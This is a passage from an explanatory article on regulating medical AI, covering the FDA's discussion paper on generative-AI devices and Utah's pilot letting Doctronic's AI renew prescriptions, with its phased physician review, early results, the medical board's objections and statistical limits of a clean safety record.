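The acne app acts with the most independence and could do the least harm, while nearly the reverse is true of the chatbot. Ranking them on a single scale would require weighing independence against harm, and the paper doesn't specify how to do that. The chatbot's rating for independence also seems too low. Giving information is less risky than acting when a professional decides how to use the information, but a person at home with a headache has only the chatbot's answer to act on.

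Neither axis measures how often the software is wrong. This makes sense if the grid is meant for deciding how much evidence a maker must supply, because that evidence should reveal the error rate. However, Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require. It also doesn't explain how the grid relates to the FDA's existing three classes of device or, perhaps most important for a developer, which generative AI tools count as devices at all.

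The FDA's discussion paper proposes assessing software by its competency, somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes two stages, benchmarking outside the clinic and then clinical confirmation. Clinical confirmation matters more, because in the British study of chatbots, the models did far better alone than the people using them. A benchmark would have missed nearly all of that gap, and so would a clinical test in which trained staff typed the questions.

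The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. That could work for an acne cream, because patients notice a rash and complain, but it would work badly for missed cancers, which monitoring might not reveal for two years.

Many of these products rely on a language model from another company, which may change it after the device maker finishes testing. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls would let the device maker detect such a change. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency a file on their model for device makers to cite. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), this file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective.

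Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and no draft guidance seems to have followed by early November, though none was due. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page on the paper, says the paper does not propose any change of policy. Covington notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on medical AI led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only years later. In the meantime the agency made policy through individual product decisions, which gives clearances like UpDoc's more weight than a single clearance would normally have.

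### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has moved faster than the FDA. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily exempt a company from state rules so that it can test a product those rules would forbid. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms on which Doctronic, a telehealth company, may let its AI renew prescriptions. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, all the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the service opened to patients around the turn of the year.

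The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* adds that the company left out injections and antibiotics for short illnesses. A renewal goes through these steps:

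1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label.
2. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines.
5. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or defers the case to a physician.

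The AI must defer to a physician if the database shows a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, or the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, as can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, and they carry very different risks. It includes vitamin E, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, where a mistake can cause a stroke or a severe bleed, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. It also includes a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming, although Doctronic promised in its proposal to focus on drugs with low potential for abuse. The same software would occupy quite different positions on the FDA's grid depending on the drug.

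Physician review shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The table follows the signed agreement, but press accounts differ from it. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has nine classes, so that rule would require 2,250 checks before the AI acted alone, rather than a single round of 250. According to *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in Fierce Healthcare, physicians check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

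Withdrawing review in stages is a sensible way to introduce such a system, because the first evidence is gathered while a physician can still stop a mistake. After-the-fact review in the second phase can also prevent some harm if it is quick. A physician who finds an error two days into a 90-day supply can phone the patient before most of the pills are taken.

The agreement's weak point is how it handles the decision to move from one phase to the next. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no targets that the company must meet. It also sets no error rate at which full review must resume, although the state can end the pilot at any time.

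Utah's newer agreements are stricter on this point. Nolla's acne app, which opened to patients in October 2026, must match the reviewing physician's decision in at least 95% of cases before physician review is reduced, according to Holland & Knight. It also must not miss any "hard stop", a reason a patient should not have the drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) puts the first phase at 100 patients and the second at 400.

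### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI deferred the other 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those deferrals overcautious.

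Fierce Healthcare adds that a second physician looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
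| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI deferred, physician thought this right | 193 |
| AI deferred, physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 3% of them, about 20 more would have been in doubt. The 91% figure is fairer, and it would not have met the 95% that Utah now requires of Nolla.

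The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, which needed high agreement to reach the next phase. They may have been scrupulous, but this conflict of interest leaves their assessments open to doubt. The state has since started an independent review.

An independent physician reading the same files could still miss a risk, because the AI had gathered the information in them. If the AI failed to ask a patient about fainting, the file would look complete and the renewal would look safe. IDx's trial avoided this problem by having the reading centre examine better images of the same eyes. In Utah, a clinician could do the equivalent by interviewing a sample of patients from scratch, with their medical records to hand, and deciding on each renewal before seeing the AI's answer.

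Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports critics' objection that the finding had not been peer-reviewed. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions, which is what Utah had approved, and physicians agreed with the AI less often when they reviewed renewals.

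Deferring too often is safer than approving too often, and the state said it welcomed the caution. But Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would work like moving a cut-off, so the system would approve cases it used to defer. The first five months provide little evidence of how safe those renewals would be.

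### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board had no part in approving the pilot. Its head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of the launch from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state in a signed letter to suspend the programme, and complained that the board had heard about the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

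The board objected on medical grounds that a renewal is a decision rather than paperwork, because each one is a chance to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. In a passage of its letter quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the board warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

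The state refused the next day. Two officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the AI asks about most of the things the board had listed. They said practising physicians had examined the plan before launch, and they invited the board to help review the results. They also objected that the board had not agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

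The state's promise of full review in Phase One is a good answer for that phase, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, which was what comes later. The board, however, compared the AI with a careful doctor. Doctronic says in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, in which case the AI's questions could be an improvement. A trial that sent some requests to the AI and others to ordinary clinics would show which comparison is more accurate, but the agreement doesn't require one.

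Renewing prescriptions without a doctor can also leave other health problems unnoticed, which a count of prescription errors would not show. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. A man who renews his blood-pressure pills online may get the right pills but miss the appointment at which a doctor would have noticed something else. The agreement reduces this risk by limiting the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician.

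Liability is less clear than it was with IDx-DR. Patients can still sue under the agreement, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But Becker's also reports that the company's terms of service disclaim liability. The state also promises not to discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber, so a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who never considered it.

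Federal law is another uncertainty. As long as a physician reviews every renewal, Doctronic could argue that its software is exempt because it only advises a professional. In the third phase nobody would review most renewals, so that exemption could not cover them. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the FDA declined to comment in January and said the matter was outside its remit. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

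Relations between the board and the state have improved, and the two now have a joint working group. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The state has also dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after the launch.

### How much a clean record proves

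About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. If this holds for all 250 patients in Phase One, it would be good news, but the rate of serious error could still be fairly high.

If each case has a probability p of a serious error, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is:

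(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true error rate were 1.2%, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 cases would be about 5%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one error, so 1.2% is the upper limit at the usual 95% level of confidence. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which puts it at about 3 ÷ n after n cases with no errors.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
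|---|---|---|
| 250 (Phase One) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (Phases One and Two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The table's limits are the highest rates that the cases cannot rule out, so the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The limits hold only if reviewers recognise every serious error. If reviewers recognise 40%, like the hypothetical reviewer in earlier sections, the limits for the two phases rise to 3% and 0.6%.

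It also assumes that every case carries the same risk, which is false for this list of drugs. With 192 entries and 250 patients, many drugs may have only one or two patients in Phase One, or none. If five of the 250 take a blood thinner and all five renewals are sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%, according to the full formula (the shortcut is too rough for such small numbers). A good record with vitamins and allergy tablets is little evidence that apixaban renewals are safe. The rule in Becker's Hospital Review, 250 checks in each class, would have solved much of this problem.

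Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops has the same weakness. If only five of its first 100 patients have a reason not to use the cream, the app could pass by catching just those five. Mistakes in treating acne have much milder consequences, which is a good reason to start there.

### Rare and grave harms

Suppose one renewal in 10,000 contains an error that kills the patient. There is about an 88% chance that none of the 1,250 cases in the first two phases would contain such an error. The system would probably enter Phase Three with no fatal errors on record, and at a million renewals a year its errors would then kill about 100 people annually.

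Sampling would reveal this slowly. At 10,000 renewals a month there would be about one fatal error a month, and a 5–10% sample would include one every 10 to 20 months on average. The reviewer would then have to recognise it from a file the AI had compiled.

Doctronic must tell the state about any harm it becomes aware of, but it may never hear of the worst cases. A patient who has a severe bleed goes to a hospital, where the staff may not know that Doctronic renewed the blood thinner. The state could find these cases by matching the renewals against hospital admissions and deaths. It could then compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. This would catch errors that don't show in the renewal records, and it would cover every renewal instead of a sample.

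The state could also end prior review drug by drug, stopping early for vitamin D while physicians continued to approve every renewal of a blood thinner or flecainide. Suppose a review costs $5, more than the $4 Doctronic charged patients for a renewal at launch. If one blood-thinner renewal in 10,000 contains a fatal error and physicians catch half of them, review costs $100,000 per death prevented. US government agencies routinely accept costs of several million dollars per death prevented. For a vitamin, where a fatal error might occur once in 100 million renewals, the same review would cost $1 billion per death prevented.
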